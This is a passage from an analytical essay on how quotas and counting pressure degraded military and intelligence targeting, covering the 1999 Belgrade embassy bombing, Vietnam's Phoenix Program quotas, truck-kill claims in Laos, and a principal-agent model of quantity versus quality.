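Clark was partly responsible for the shortage. Air planners had briefed him on at least 120 targets before the war, but he submitted only 51 for approval, even though General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was asking for more. This account comes from *Wesley Clark's War* (2001), a hostile review of Clark's memoir in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which champions air power. Approval took about two weeks because each target had to pass through both American and NATO channels.

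Allied governments could also veto targets. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the US Senate that France had done so repeatedly and may have prolonged the war, Tully (1999) reported for the broadcaster RFE/RL. At the start of the second week, NATO had only about 100 approved targets. By the end of the first month, as many as 80% of strikes were repeat strikes on fixed sites. Some of these made sense, since the Serbs repaired equipment quickly and a large base contains many separate targets, but many did not, and aircrews complained about risking their lives to bomb rubble.

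The demand for 2,000 targets came after the first few nights of bombing had failed to change Milosevic's position. The evidence is a postwar history of the campaign, which describes intense pressure from Clark on the planners. No deadline or penalty is known, so the number was closer to a goal than to a strict quota. It was far more than NATO had struck by May 10, when a Pentagon official put the total at about 270 targets, many of them hit several times, according to USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*.

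targets struck per day = 270 / 48 ≈ 5.6

days needed to strike 2,000 = 2,000 / 5.6 ≈ 357

At that pace, the list would have lasted almost a year. Clark may have wanted a surplus because he expected governments to reject many of the proposals, or because he hoped to bomb much faster once more aircraft arrived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of his memoir, Clark thought that attacking Serbian troops and police in Kosovo would hurt Milosevic more than attacking fixed sites in Serbia. Pilots who had identified such forces could bomb them without the two-week approval. That is a good argument for sending more aircraft to Kosovo, but it doesn't explain the need for a list of 2,000 targets.

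Planners never reached 2,000 targets. NATO's master file grew from 169 targets before the war to 976 at the end, about ten a day, and governments still had to approve the additions individually. Much of the growth came from a wider definition of a target. Around the time of a NATO summit in late April, the alliance began to target what its officials called the pillars of Milosevic's power, which included the media and the economy as well as the security forces. Planners added refineries, bridges and factories to the list. The governments had political reasons for this change, so Clark's demand does not fully explain it.

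Counting aim points, the spots that bombs are meant to hit, would have been an easier way to get close to 2,000. A single airfield can have dozens. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said in May that the alliance had struck 1,900 aim points, or about seven for each of the 270 targets, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*. Nobody is known to have presented one figure as the other, but a superior who asks for a number without saying what to count could be given either.

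Short complains in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that professional soldiers, sailors and airmen did not pick the targets, and he calls the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design". He wanted to attack the leadership in Belgrade from the start. A longer target list would not have satisfied him unless it included the targets that politicians kept refusing.

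### How the embassy became a target

The CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, which tracks the spread of weapons, proposed bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement. The division had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in choosing targets. It had the correct street address, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and the available maps did not show the building.

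The CIA therefore estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. *New York Times reports on embassy bombing investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's April 2000 inquiry by the media-watch group FAIR, describes the method. It works only if the numbers on neighboring streets rise at the same rate from the same end. It can get a person on foot to roughly the right block, where they can find the building by reading the signs on the doors, but a bomb can't correct the error that way. The CIA chose a building that had been the Chinese embassy since 1996. The real headquarters was farther south on the same street.

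A CIA officer then downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The form made the nomination look like "a more advanced proposal than it was", according to the Times, as quoted by FAIR. Recipients could easily have assumed that specialists had already done the basic work. The Los Angeles Times reported that American and NATO planners reviewed and approved the target, but the later inquiry found that the Joint Chiefs had never reviewed it thoroughly. The reasons are unclear, and all of the chiefs refused to be interviewed.

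Eight days before the strike, another CIA analyst tried to stop it, according to FAIR's summary. Targeting was outside his job and he wasn't supposed to know which buildings were on the list, but he phoned an official at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made the Pentagon's maps. He said he had heard informally that the directorate was 1,000 yards south of the chosen building. Other accounts put it only about a block away. The mapping official tried to arrange a meeting but failed. Working-level staff at the US military's European headquarters also had doubts, but these never reached senior officers.

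The analyst warned that the building was the wrong one, though he did not know it was an embassy. His warning should have been enough to delay the strike, because the intended target was a procurement office and nothing suggests that it was about to move.

The bombs killed three Chinese citizens and injured 27 other people, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report by the US Congress's research service. Shea said at the time that only 12 of the 9,000 bombs and missiles used in the war, or 0.13%, had gone astray. That figure measures whether weapons landed where crews had aimed them, as the bombs that hit the embassy did.

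### Several databases with the same error

Undersecretary of State Pickering gave the Chinese government the official American explanation that June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). He described three basic failures: the method of locating the directorate was badly flawed, none of the military and intelligence databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, and nobody caught either mistake during the review.

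The databases were supposed to catch errors of this kind. NATO's no-strike list was meant to include embassies, and the intelligence agencies checked it. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and nobody had entered the new address, although American diplomats had visited the building. So each search around the target's coordinates came back clear. If both databases relied on the same old address, the second clear result added no information, though it must have seemed reassuring.

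Some invented numbers show how little extra checks can help. Suppose that each database has a 10% chance of missing an embassy because of its own clerical mistakes. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that all of them have the same outdated address. The chance that every check fails is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ, where n is the number of databases

| Databases checked | Chance all fail, if errors are independent | Chance all fail, with a 5% risk of a shared error |
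|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Checking three databases instead of one makes a failure 100 times less likely if their errors are independent, but the shared error keeps the risk at 5% or higher no matter how many databases staff check. Calling a diplomat who had visited the embassy would have been more useful than checking another database.

The analyst who raised doubts was useful because his information came from a conversation and didn't depend on the records that had misled everyone else. But in the review process, his informal tip counted for less than several official databases that agreed with one another.

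A perfect no-strike list would have saved the embassy, but it would not have saved an ordinary apartment block if the CIA's method had led there, because the building would not have been on the list. Reviewers needed separate evidence that the building was the directorate, but they mostly looked for reasons not to hit it. One official at the May 10 briefing said that nobody had been "going out looking for the Chinese embassy" while developing the target.

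No machine-learning system was involved. People chose the building, and the databases returned what people had entered. But any software that combines many sources can have the same problem, because several of them may have copied the same record. The school in Minab likewise kept an old label through repeated reviews.

In March 1999, two months before the bombing, CIA director George Tenet issued a secret document that listed the poor state of intelligence databases among his main concerns, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000). He wanted the agencies to keep the databases ready for the military's daily use instead of updating them only when a crisis began. Some officials also blamed a 1996 reorganization that moved the CIA's photo interpreters into the Pentagon's mapping agency, after which many of the most experienced interpreters quit.

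### China's rejection of the explanation

China did not accept that the bombing was an accident, and it had some grounds for suspicion. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) quotes American officials and a Western diplomat who said that the bombs destroyed the embassy's intelligence center and that two of the three people killed were intelligence officers, not journalists. One Pentagon official said this was "exactly why they don't buy our explanation".

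Later in 1999, the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that NATO had attacked the embassy on purpose. The New York Times then investigated and found no evidence of a deliberate attack. In These Times (2000), a left-wing American magazine, argued that the details in the New York Times story gave more reason for doubt than the newspaper acknowledged in its conclusion.

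An accident is still the much more likely explanation. A plot would have required people in several agencies to keep quiet, and the predictable damage to relations with China was far greater than any benefit from destroying one listening post. The analyst's phone call also fits a mistake better, since he was worried about the location of the directorate. But according to the official account, the world's best-funded intelligence agencies didn't know the address of a major embassy, and Beijing understandably found that hard to believe.

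The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured, and agreed to seek $28 million for the embassy building. In April 2000, after Beijing had repeatedly called for punishment, the CIA fired one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, including a senior official (Swan 2000, *CIA-Embassy*, Voice of America). The agency conceded that people at all levels were to blame.

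### Did the demand for targets cause the mistake?

According to the history that reports Clark's demand for 2,000 targets, the demand was a considerable part of the reason for the embassy bombing. In its account, the scramble to find and justify so many targets led an office with no targeting experience to nominate one.

The CIA's own statements give this some support. When it announced the punishments, the agency said it had lacked formal procedures for nominating targets, and a lawyer for some of the officers said they had been asked to improvise. Both statements appear in Symonds (2000), *CIA disciplines seven officers over NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy*, an article on a socialist site that doubts the official account. The lawyer was defending clients and had an obvious reason to blame the people who gave the orders. Still, the CIA was probably in a hurry if it let staff nominate targets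 before it had rules for doing so.

The three failures Pickering listed don't include pressure for targets. According to The Independent, Tenet revealed at a congressional hearing in July 1999 that the building was the only target the CIA had nominated in the war. The newspaper attributed the error to the Pentagon mapping agency's failure to update its information. Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified at the same hearing and promised to change the targeting procedures (Hamre, 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). These officials had reason to prefer an explanation based on maps and databases to one that blamed a commander who had just won a war.

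The CIA's single nomination counts against the theory that Clark's goal of 2,000 targets drove the agency. If it had been straining to help reach that number, it should have nominated more than one. In CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), written a week after the strike, the Balkan Task Force, the agency's main group working on the war, says it had not formally nominated any targets. It had offered ideas, told planners which targets to avoid, and argued that bombing Serbian units in the field would do more good than bombing air defenses. The division that did nominate a target tracked arms dealing, so it may have had its own reasons for wanting an arms agency destroyed.

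The demand also can't explain the outdated databases, which had been wrong since 1996. The pace of the bombing wasn't to blame either. NATO was hitting fewer than six different targets a day, and staff had at least eight days after the analyst's call to look at the building again.

Clark's pressure more plausibly affected who proposed targets and how closely anyone read the proposals. With about ten new entries a day going into the master file, reviewers had far more candidates to check than the air force had targets to bomb, and a completed form from the CIA would have been welcome. The reviewers' testimony could confirm this, but the Joint Chiefs refused to give interviews, so the Times had no explanation for the missing review.

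Afterward, NATO officials announced a strict rule requiring people with first-hand knowledge of a target to review it. This was a sensible response to the shared error, because such people don't depend on the databases. On the first day after NATO resumed bombing Belgrade, its aircraft damaged the Libyan embassy and the homes of three European ambassadors, and hit a hospital, killing four people. The rule could not have prevented bombs from missing or their blast from reaching nearby buildings.

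## Monthly quotas and truck counts in the Vietnam War

Officials in South Vietnam set monthly quotas for local forces thirty years before General Clark reportedly wanted 2,000 targets for a single war. The Phoenix Program's goal in 1969 was to "neutralize" 1,800 members of the enemy's civilian organization a month by killing them, capturing them or persuading them to defect. During the same war, the US Air Force reported the results of its bombing of supply routes in Laos as a count of trucks destroyed or damaged. By 1971 it claimed to have hit several times as many trucks as analysts thought were there.

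### Phoenix and its records

The Viet Cong, the Communist movement fighting the South Vietnamese government, had tax collectors, couriers and village administrators as well as soldiers. American officials called these civilians the Viet Cong infrastructure. Finlayson's *Counterinsurgency* (2007) describes Phoenix as a set of programs that tried to destroy this infrastructure. Phoenix began in 1968, mainly to get police, militia and army units to share what they knew about suspects. The CIA's *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program In Vietnam* (1969), a fact sheet for the US Senate, presents Phoenix as protection against Viet Cong terrorism, which killed 5,400 South Vietnamese in 1968.

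Staff in district and province offices copied details from dossiers onto standard worksheets. The national police then transferred them to punch cards and magnetic tape, using an IBM 360 computer. People chose the suspects, and the computer only stored and counted their records. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyzed the surviving database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and lists 73,712 suspects.

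Staff entered 48,074 of the suspects, about two-thirds, in the national database only after they had been neutralized. The other 25,638 were at large when staff opened their records, and staff later updated only 6.6% of those records to show that the suspect had been neutralized. The database therefore mostly recorded neutralizations that had already happened. But local offices kept their own blacklists, and more than half of the people killed or captured had been on one.

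The program called a suspect "confirmed" if three sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified the person. Douglass found that converting the surviving file to a modern format had turned blanks in the "confirmed" field into "No". As a result, all 48,074 people entered after the event appear unconfirmed, whatever the evidence against them.

### The goal of 1,800 a month

CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969), a secret memo defending the program, confirms the goal of 1,800 a month. It puts the total for the first eight months of 1969 at 12,156, or 84% of the 14,400 required. But the memo's own monthly table adds up to more:

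2,393 + 1,230 + 1,481 + 1,795 + 1,462 + 1,343 + 1,790 + 1,839 = 13,333

13,333 / 14,400 ≈ 93%

The goal was ambitious but not absurd. The monthly average was 1,315 in 1968, but nearly 2,370 from November 1968 through January 1969. The memo argues that a goal should exceed what staff can already do, because if schools had set goals by initial ability, "teen-agers might still be playing with finger paints". It also admits that the numbers were largely arbitrary and existed mainly to let managers compare districts. Managers in Saigon, unlike district chiefs, could not judge local progress without them.

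In April, July and August the totals were within about 2% of 1,800. Staff may have been working toward that number, but eight months are too few to show it. Two of those three totals also fell slightly short, which would be unlikely if staff were inflating them to reach 1,800.

A high count of neutralizations did not mean that the Viet Cong were losing their ability to operate. The Phoenix program reported 2,372 neutralizations in December 1968, its highest monthly total that year. In the middle of that month, the CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (1968) described encouraging progress but no significant reduction in the Communists' ability to carry out essential activities. A year later, Washington's *Evening Star* (reproduced by Readex) reported that intelligence analysts doubted the program had done much damage to the top of the organization.

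### Who counted toward the quota

A courier counted as much toward the monthly quota of 1,800 as a province leader. In the later database, about half of the people neutralized held voluntary or support positions. About a fifth were full party members, and about a fifth worked at district level or higher. Of the 24,285 people on the most-wanted list, 65% were still at large. This figure understates how well the program caught leaders, because staff rarely opened a national record on a minor suspect before capture.

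Any large organization has more couriers than leaders, so the high share of low-ranking people doesn't prove that the quota distorted the program. The CIA memo makes this argument and points out that 23% of those neutralized in August 1969 worked at district level or higher. Douglass also thinks the later shares may reflect the makeup of the Viet Cong. Still, a unit short of its quota at the end of the month could fill it much more easily with couriers than with leaders.

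Sometimes a person nobody was looking for provided useful intelligence. To Van Xiem, an official in the Viet Cong's farmers' association, was not on any blacklist when he defected in March 1971. Staff entered his neutralization in the database four days later. When interrogators questioned him in July, he gave details about 52 other people, but the monthly count did not reflect how much he knew.

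Three practices made the totals less reliable:

- **Labels after death.** According to a history of Phoenix quoted in *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011), South Vietnamese forces often assigned high ranks to corpses of people who had been minor Communists or not Communists at all. An Israeli intelligence source described a similar promotion of the dead in Gaza.
- **Repeated defections.** The same history quotes a claim that a Viet Cong member could almost make a living by surrendering in one province after another under different names.
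- **Arrest and release.** The CIA memo calls the return of "neutralized" people to their old areas a serious problem and blames it mainly on a lack of detention space. If the police arrested one of them again, the same person could count twice.

A quota gave units a reason to call a dead villager a Communist, but they also had other reasons, such as hiding the killing of a civilian.

### How many had been targets

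Forces did not set out to find most of the people they neutralized. The database marks 12,630 people as specific targets of an operation and 32,467 as not specifically targeted. Of the specific targets, 43% died:

specific targets killed = 0.43 × 12,630 ≈ 5,430

share of all deaths = 5,430 / 15,438 ≈ 35%

Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analyzed the war for the US secretary of defense, counted 616 suspects whom Phoenix forces had targeted and killed between January 1970 and March 1971. That is about 41 a month, compared with 181 a month in the database.

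The two figures cover different periods, but they probably differ mainly because they count killings by different forces. Thayer counted deaths caused by Phoenix's own forces, while the database includes killings by every unit that reported to it. Two local militias and the Special Police accounted for about two-thirds of the killings and captures in the database. Some units may also have recorded people as specific targets after killing or capturing them.

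### Colby's defense and the critics

William Colby, who ran the American side of the pacification effort and later became director of the CIA, testified before Congress about Phoenix in 1971. According to Library of War's *The Phoenix Program*, he defended its legal structure but admitted that abuses had occurred. K. Barton Osborn, a former adviser, testified to conduct outside the program's guidelines and called Phoenix a "depersonalized murder program". Later critics, including the writers Douglas Valentine and Nick Turse, have argued that quota pressure led to arbitrary killings and that many of the people neutralized were civilians or minor figures.

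The database supports Colby on one point. Of the 49,756 people it lists as neutralized, 45% were captured, 31% were killed and 24% defected. Douglass concludes that Phoenix was not predominantly an assassination program. Official statistics from Colby's time also attributed only about 12% of the deaths to Phoenix operations. Most of the others presumably died in ordinary fighting and were identified afterward.

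The Phoenix total included other units' results, which helps defend the program against the charge of murder but makes the total a worse measure of intelligence work. If a militia patrol killed a man in an ambush and later found his name on a list, the list may have played no part in his death. According to the CIA memo, this didn't matter, because Phoenix was meant to coordinate other units and record the enemy's losses. That is a fair description of the program's purpose, but managers could not use the total to judge how well Phoenix coordinated those units, because it didn't separate Phoenix's contribution from theirs.

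HistoryNet reports that the CIA counted some 80,000 people neutralized from 1968 to 1972, about a third of them killed, and notes that there is no way to prove they were all Viet Cong agents. The critics are therefore right that the totals include an unknown number of mistakes, but nobody can tell from the totals how many of them the quota caused.

### Stricter definitions and the sentencing rule

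American and South Vietnamese authorities tried to correct the count by applying a stricter definition of membership, starting with the reports for February 1969. The goal of 1,800 had already been set by then.

| People neutralized | January 1969 | February 1969 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 542 | 376 | −31% |
| Captured | 1,483 | 624 | −58% |
| Defected | 368 | 230 | −38% |
| Total | 2,393 | 1,230 | −49% |
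| District level or higher | 532 | 190 | −64% |

The total fell by almost half. The Tet holiday and a new Communist offensive, both in February, may explain part of the drop. But careless earlier reporting would also produce this pattern. Officials could question a prisoner and find that he was unimportant, but they could not check a dead man's label that way. The number of supposedly high-ranking people fell most, perhaps because many of the ranks reported in January would not have met the new standard.

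By August the total was back to 1,839 people. If the stricter definition had removed half of the names in February, the August total would have been more than 3,600 under the old rules. Either the program improved a great deal in six months or staff learned what a report had to contain for a name to count, and the monthly totals don't show which.

Officials later counted captives as neutralized only after they had been sentenced, so units no longer got credit for arresting people and letting them go. A sentence didn't establish that a captive was guilty, since a weak case could still lead to one. The rule also gave a unit short of its quota a new reason to prefer killing suspects to capturing them, because deaths counted immediately.

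The records show no clear effect from the sentencing rule. Captives made up 72% of the people neutralized in 1968 and 43% in August 1969, when the monthly tables still counted captures. They make up 45% in the later database, so most of the decline came before the rule. The database has separate fields for arrest, sentence and release, and its 22,215 captives may include people who were never sentenced. Douglass left the sentencing and release fields for future work. Those fields would be the best place to look for the rule's effect, because they could show whether courts began sentencing more captives or whether the same people kept returning.

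### From a sensor to a claimed truck

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungles of Laos. The United States used a system called Igloo White to find trucks there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), aircraft dropped battery-powered sensors in strings along the roads. Some hung in trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Thunder, wind and frogs could also set off the sensors.

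An aircraft circling overhead relayed the sensor signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where IBM computers matched each signal to a sensor's position. If several sensors in a string went off in sequence, the timing gave a convoy's direction and speed. In an operation called Commando Bolt, the computer predicted when the trucks would pass a chosen point, and waiting aircraft bombed that point. The sensors could not locate an individual truck, so crews usually scattered small bombs over an area. If no trucks came while an aircraft was waiting, the crew bombed a fixed target from that day's list.

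The claim then depended on what the crew could see from the air, often at night. CHECO (2020), a reposted Air Force report on operations in Laos in 1970–71, says that weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of Commando Bolt strikes on trucks over nine months. Crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving targets, or one for every 7.7 strikes. Air Force analysts thought this was too low. But General Alton Slay, who ran operations at the Seventh Air Force, the command responsible for the bombing, thought nobody could prove that Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

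Most of the claimed trucks did not come from Igloo White at all. In the 1969–70 dry season, the center sent only about 4% of the truck movements it detected to the airborne command post, which passed on about one in eight of those to an aircraft:

0.04 × 1/8 = 0.5% of detected movements

Trucks hit with this help made up less than 1% of the claims. The center then began sending alerts directly to aircraft, and in March and April 1971 the alerts accounted for 20% of claims. CHECO cautions that the crews might have found many of these trucks anyway.

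AC-130 gunships were slow aircraft with their own night cameras and heat sensors. They received credit for 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks claimed as destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 dry season, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005).

### More trucks than the trail had

Intelligence analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at the end of that season. The Air Force had claimed six times as many. This doesn't by itself make the claims false, because North Vietnam could send new trucks and crews could hit a repaired truck again. But the campaign lasted 203 days:

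trucks claimed per day = 20,926 / 203 ≈ 103

days to hit 3,375 trucks = 3,375 / 103 ≈ 33

At that rate, the Air Force would have hit the equivalent of the whole fleet every month, and the traffic kept moving.

As early as November 1967, the American ambassador to Laos predicted, too optimistically, that the trail's entire stock of trucks would be gone by the end of the year if the current rate of success continued. CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* gives that month's claims as 531 trucks destroyed and 198 damaged. In 1968 the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 11,000 trucks.

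The agencies in Washington discounted the claims. CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) gives the formula:

effective losses = 75% of trucks reported destroyed + 25% of trucks reported damaged

For 1971, the Air Force reported 17,757 trucks destroyed and about 7,330 damaged. The formula reduced the total to 15,150, a cut of about 40%. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the agencies discounted 75% of the claims, but they kept 75% of the trucks reported destroyed.

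Even this was probably not enough. From 1965 through 1971 the formula gives total losses of about 47,400, while North Vietnam imported an estimated 36,400 trucks. It had 10,000 to 12,000 in the early years of the war, so by the end of 1971 it should have had almost none:

10,000 + 36,400 − 47,400 = −1,000

12,000 + 36,400 − 47,400 = 1,000

The actual estimate was 18,000 to 23,000, about double the early figure. If the import and inventory estimates were right, total losses were between 23,400 and 30,400, roughly half of the 54,319 trucks the Air Force had reported destroyed. According to the CIA memo, the import estimate may have been too low, in which case the real losses were higher.

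Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos, and concluded that the claims were a reasonable basis for discussion. The match would be good evidence if the imports had only replaced losses, but the total stock of trucks was growing. Nalty argues that North Vietnam may have ordered so many trucks in 1971 to prepare for its invasion of the South the following spring.

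### Changing what counted as a truck kill

Officers who took part in the campaign disagreed about the truck counts. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that crews claimed a truck only if it blew up or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in a control center, called the totals "impossible to prove". The commander of another unit said the pilots who directed strikes were "telling commanders what they want to hear". No monthly quota for trucks is known, so these accounts are at most evidence of informal pressure.

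The Air Force tried to check gunship crews' claims with videotape. Fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits. The unverified hits may still have been real, and a verified hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

Whether a truck was listed as damaged or destroyed depended on the crew's judgment. Crews of the B-57G, a bomber modified for night attacks, reported destroying or damaging more than 1,900 trucks in 1970–71 and listed fewer than 100 of them as only damaged. CHECO treats this as a sign of the aircraft's effectiveness, but it could also mean that the crews were quick to call a truck destroyed. They listed about 95% of their trucks as destroyed, compared with 71% for the Air Force's claims as a whole in 1971. The intelligence agencies' formula gave a truck reported destroyed three times the weight of one reported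 damaged.

| How the trucks were counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force claims, destroyed or damaged | October 1970 to April 1971 | 20,926 |
| The same claims under revised criteria | October 1970 to April 1971 | about 19,400 |
| Air Force claims, destroyed or damaged | All of 1971 | about 25,100 |
| Intelligence agencies' effective losses | All of 1971 | 15,150 |

The Air Force's revised criteria removed about 1,500 trucks, or 7%, from the dry-season total, compared with the agencies' 40% reduction. The Air Force's revised total was still nearly six times the estimated number of trucks in southern Laos.

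The command also estimated how much cargo got through, first reporting that only 11.7% of the 60,158 tons that entered Laos that season had escaped destruction or use along the way. General William Momyer, a former Seventh Air Force commander who considered the campaign a success, later estimated that about a quarter reached the troops in South Vietnam. According to Nalty, Thayer suggested that more than two-thirds of the supplies sent down the trail reached the battlefield, and that these were only about one-twentieth of North Vietnam's imports.

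In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, some of which had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who investigated the failure, concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

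## What the counts changed and where the cases differ

Officials put a required number in writing in only two of the programs, Phoenix and ICE's 2017 plan for vetting visa holders. In the others, the demand was spoken or implied, or there is no record of one. The fifth column of the table shows which of the five ways of raising a count appear in the evidence: a lower threshold, a wider definition, a shorter review, reuse of old entries and generous counting.

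| Case | Who wanted the number | Quota or pressure | What they counted | How the count rose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Targets Directorate | Army leadership | Informal pressure | New targets | Wider definition, shorter review | Official statements, anonymous staff |
| Gaza, Lavender | Superiors whom B. does not identify | Informal pressure | People marked for attack | Lower threshold, wider definition, shorter review | Six anonymous officers; the military disputes parts |
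| Iran war, 2026 | Unclear | Informal rush | Targets ready for the first strikes | Shorter review, old entries | Anonymous officials; unpublished inquiry |
| ICE leads, 2017 | ICE | Written, 10,000 a year | Leads | None documented | ICE's own document, but no results |
| ICE arrests, 2025 | Miller and Noem | Public goal; spoken quota for one team | Arrests | Wider definition, begun before the goal | Sworn testimony about one team |
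| Xinjiang | Regional and county officials | Spoken percentages in some places | People detained | Old entries | Leaked bulletins, interviews with local officials |
| NSA phone tips | Nobody known | None known | Tips | None documented | Official review, partly blacked out |
| Fusion centers | Homeland Security | Informal pressure | Reports filed | Probably a lower threshold | Senate subcommittee; the department disputes it |
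| Kosovo | General Clark | Goal of 2,000, no known deadline | Targets | Wider definition | Postwar history, official figures |
| Phoenix | American and South Vietnamese officials | Written, 1,800 a month | People killed, captured or defected | Generous counting | CIA memo, surviving database |
| Trucks in Laos | Air commanders, by some accounts | Informal at most | Trucks hit | Generous counting | Official histories, CIA estimates |

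A wider definition appears in four of the eleven rows, more than any other method, perhaps partly because it is the easiest to discover. A new category of target usually needs an order, and officials often announce it, while a changed score threshold may leave only an entry in a log. B. is the only witness in the cases who describes lowering a score threshold to get more names.

The table can't show how often counting does harm, because most of these programs drew attention when something went wrong or someone leaked documents. An office that met its output goal and kept its standards would probably never have been investigated. The harm doesn't depend much on how formal the demand was. Two of the best-documented mistaken strikes, on the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab, happened without a strict quota.

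### Why rewarding quantity can reduce quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), models a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its opening example, if teachers' pay depends on test scores, they have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

The same model can describe an analyst who divides the day between producing names, which a superior counts, and checking them, which nobody measures:

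pay = α × (names counted) + β

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each name. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that an hour of checking names is as tiring as an hour of producing them. If α is zero, the analyst has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as instructed. If α is above zero, every hour moved from checking to producing raises the analyst's pay without adding effort, so the analyst stops checking.

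In an invented example, the value of an analyst's day is the number of hours spent checking names multiplied by the number spent producing them, so unchecked names are worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the analyst works eight hours and splits them evenly between the two tasks. With a reward for each name, the analyst works ten hours and spends them all producing names.

fixed wage: 4 × 4 = 16

reward per name: 0 × 10 = 0

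The reward makes the analyst work harder, but the resulting work is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, a fixed wage is the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

Real analysts are unlikely to stop checking completely, since most presumably don't want to kill or arrest the wrong person. The result also weakens if the two tasks help each other. An analyst who examines one suspect's contacts closely may find more suspects, so a reward for names would encourage some checking too. In a military or a police force, α is seldom money, but it can be a promotion, a superior's approval or no longer being shouted at.

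The fusion centers fit the model best, because the department counted officials' reports without evaluating them. The source in Israel's Targets Directorate described much the same arrangement. ICE's contract for leads and the Phoenix quota also gave equal credit for important and trivial cases. The truck claims in Laos fit a variation in which workers manipulate the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

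The model doesn't explain the NSA's tips, because nobody is known to have rewarded the agency for sending more. It is also a poor fit for Minab, where senior commanders reportedly waived the warnings themselves.

The model assumes that the employer wants quality but can't measure it. That may not hold for Xinjiang, where officials had instructions to detain everyone "who ought to be taken", or for Netanyahu, if he really said he wasn't interested in targets. When leaders want mass detention or destruction for its own sake, a careless list serves their purpose, and changing how they reward analysts won't fix the list.

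### Better intelligence, accepted errors and old data

A longer target list may reflect better intelligence. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, attributes the scale of the American strikes on Iran to decades of accumulated data. If that is right, staff didn't need to lower their standards to find the first day's targets.

The best way to tell whether better intelligence or a lower threshold added names to the list is to check those names. In the first section's invented example, 69% of the names added by the first cut in the threshold were wrong, while none of those added by better data were. A careful check of 100 added names would easily detect a difference that large. A quicker test is to apply the old threshold to the new scores. If most of the added names disappear, the lower threshold added them. This test requires someone to have saved the old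 threshold, and no military has published one. B.'s account is evidence against better intelligence as the explanation on the days he describes.

Staff may instead have been carrying out their leaders' earlier decision to accept more errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, favor this explanation for Lavender. In a footnote citing The Washington Post, they write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the army's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Their point about commanders could hold even if the early reports were correct, since commanders could have accepted a 20-second check.

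Knowing when Lavender's threshold changed would help show whether policy or pressure set it. A threshold set by policy should change when an order changes and stay the same on busy and quiet days, while one that responds to pressure should fall when the list of targets is short. The Israeli military could settle the question by comparing Lavender's daily setting with the number of targets waiting that day. B. describes a threshold that responded to pressure, though commanders may have approved a range of settings and let units choose within it. The distinction affects who is responsible, because commanders who accept a known error rate have made a decision that others can judge.

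RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) attributes the failure at Minab to faulty historical data and a lack of diligence in checking it, which cuts to civilian-protection staff probably made worse. The embassy strike in Belgrade is an even clearer case of failure from old data, because the error was years old when the bombing began. If old data alone caused these failures, the same mistakes would have happened in a slower campaign.

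CENTCOM could test this on the entries whose warnings commanders bypassed. Suppose investigators later establish that 20 of 200 such entries were wrong, and a separate team, given only the files and a normal amount of time, catches 15 of the 20. Haste would then account for most of the failures. If the team caught only two, the ordinary review would be the main problem. The school passed several peacetime reviews, which suggests the team would catch few errors. But those reviews may have been routine, and planners usually look more closely at a building they are about to bomb.

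### US Bank and the alerts it didn't want

Managing by numbers can also push a threshold too high. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, used software called SearchSpace to find them. In a 2018 statement of facts drawn up with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, its parent company accepted that the bank had for years limited alerts to the number its staff could handle.

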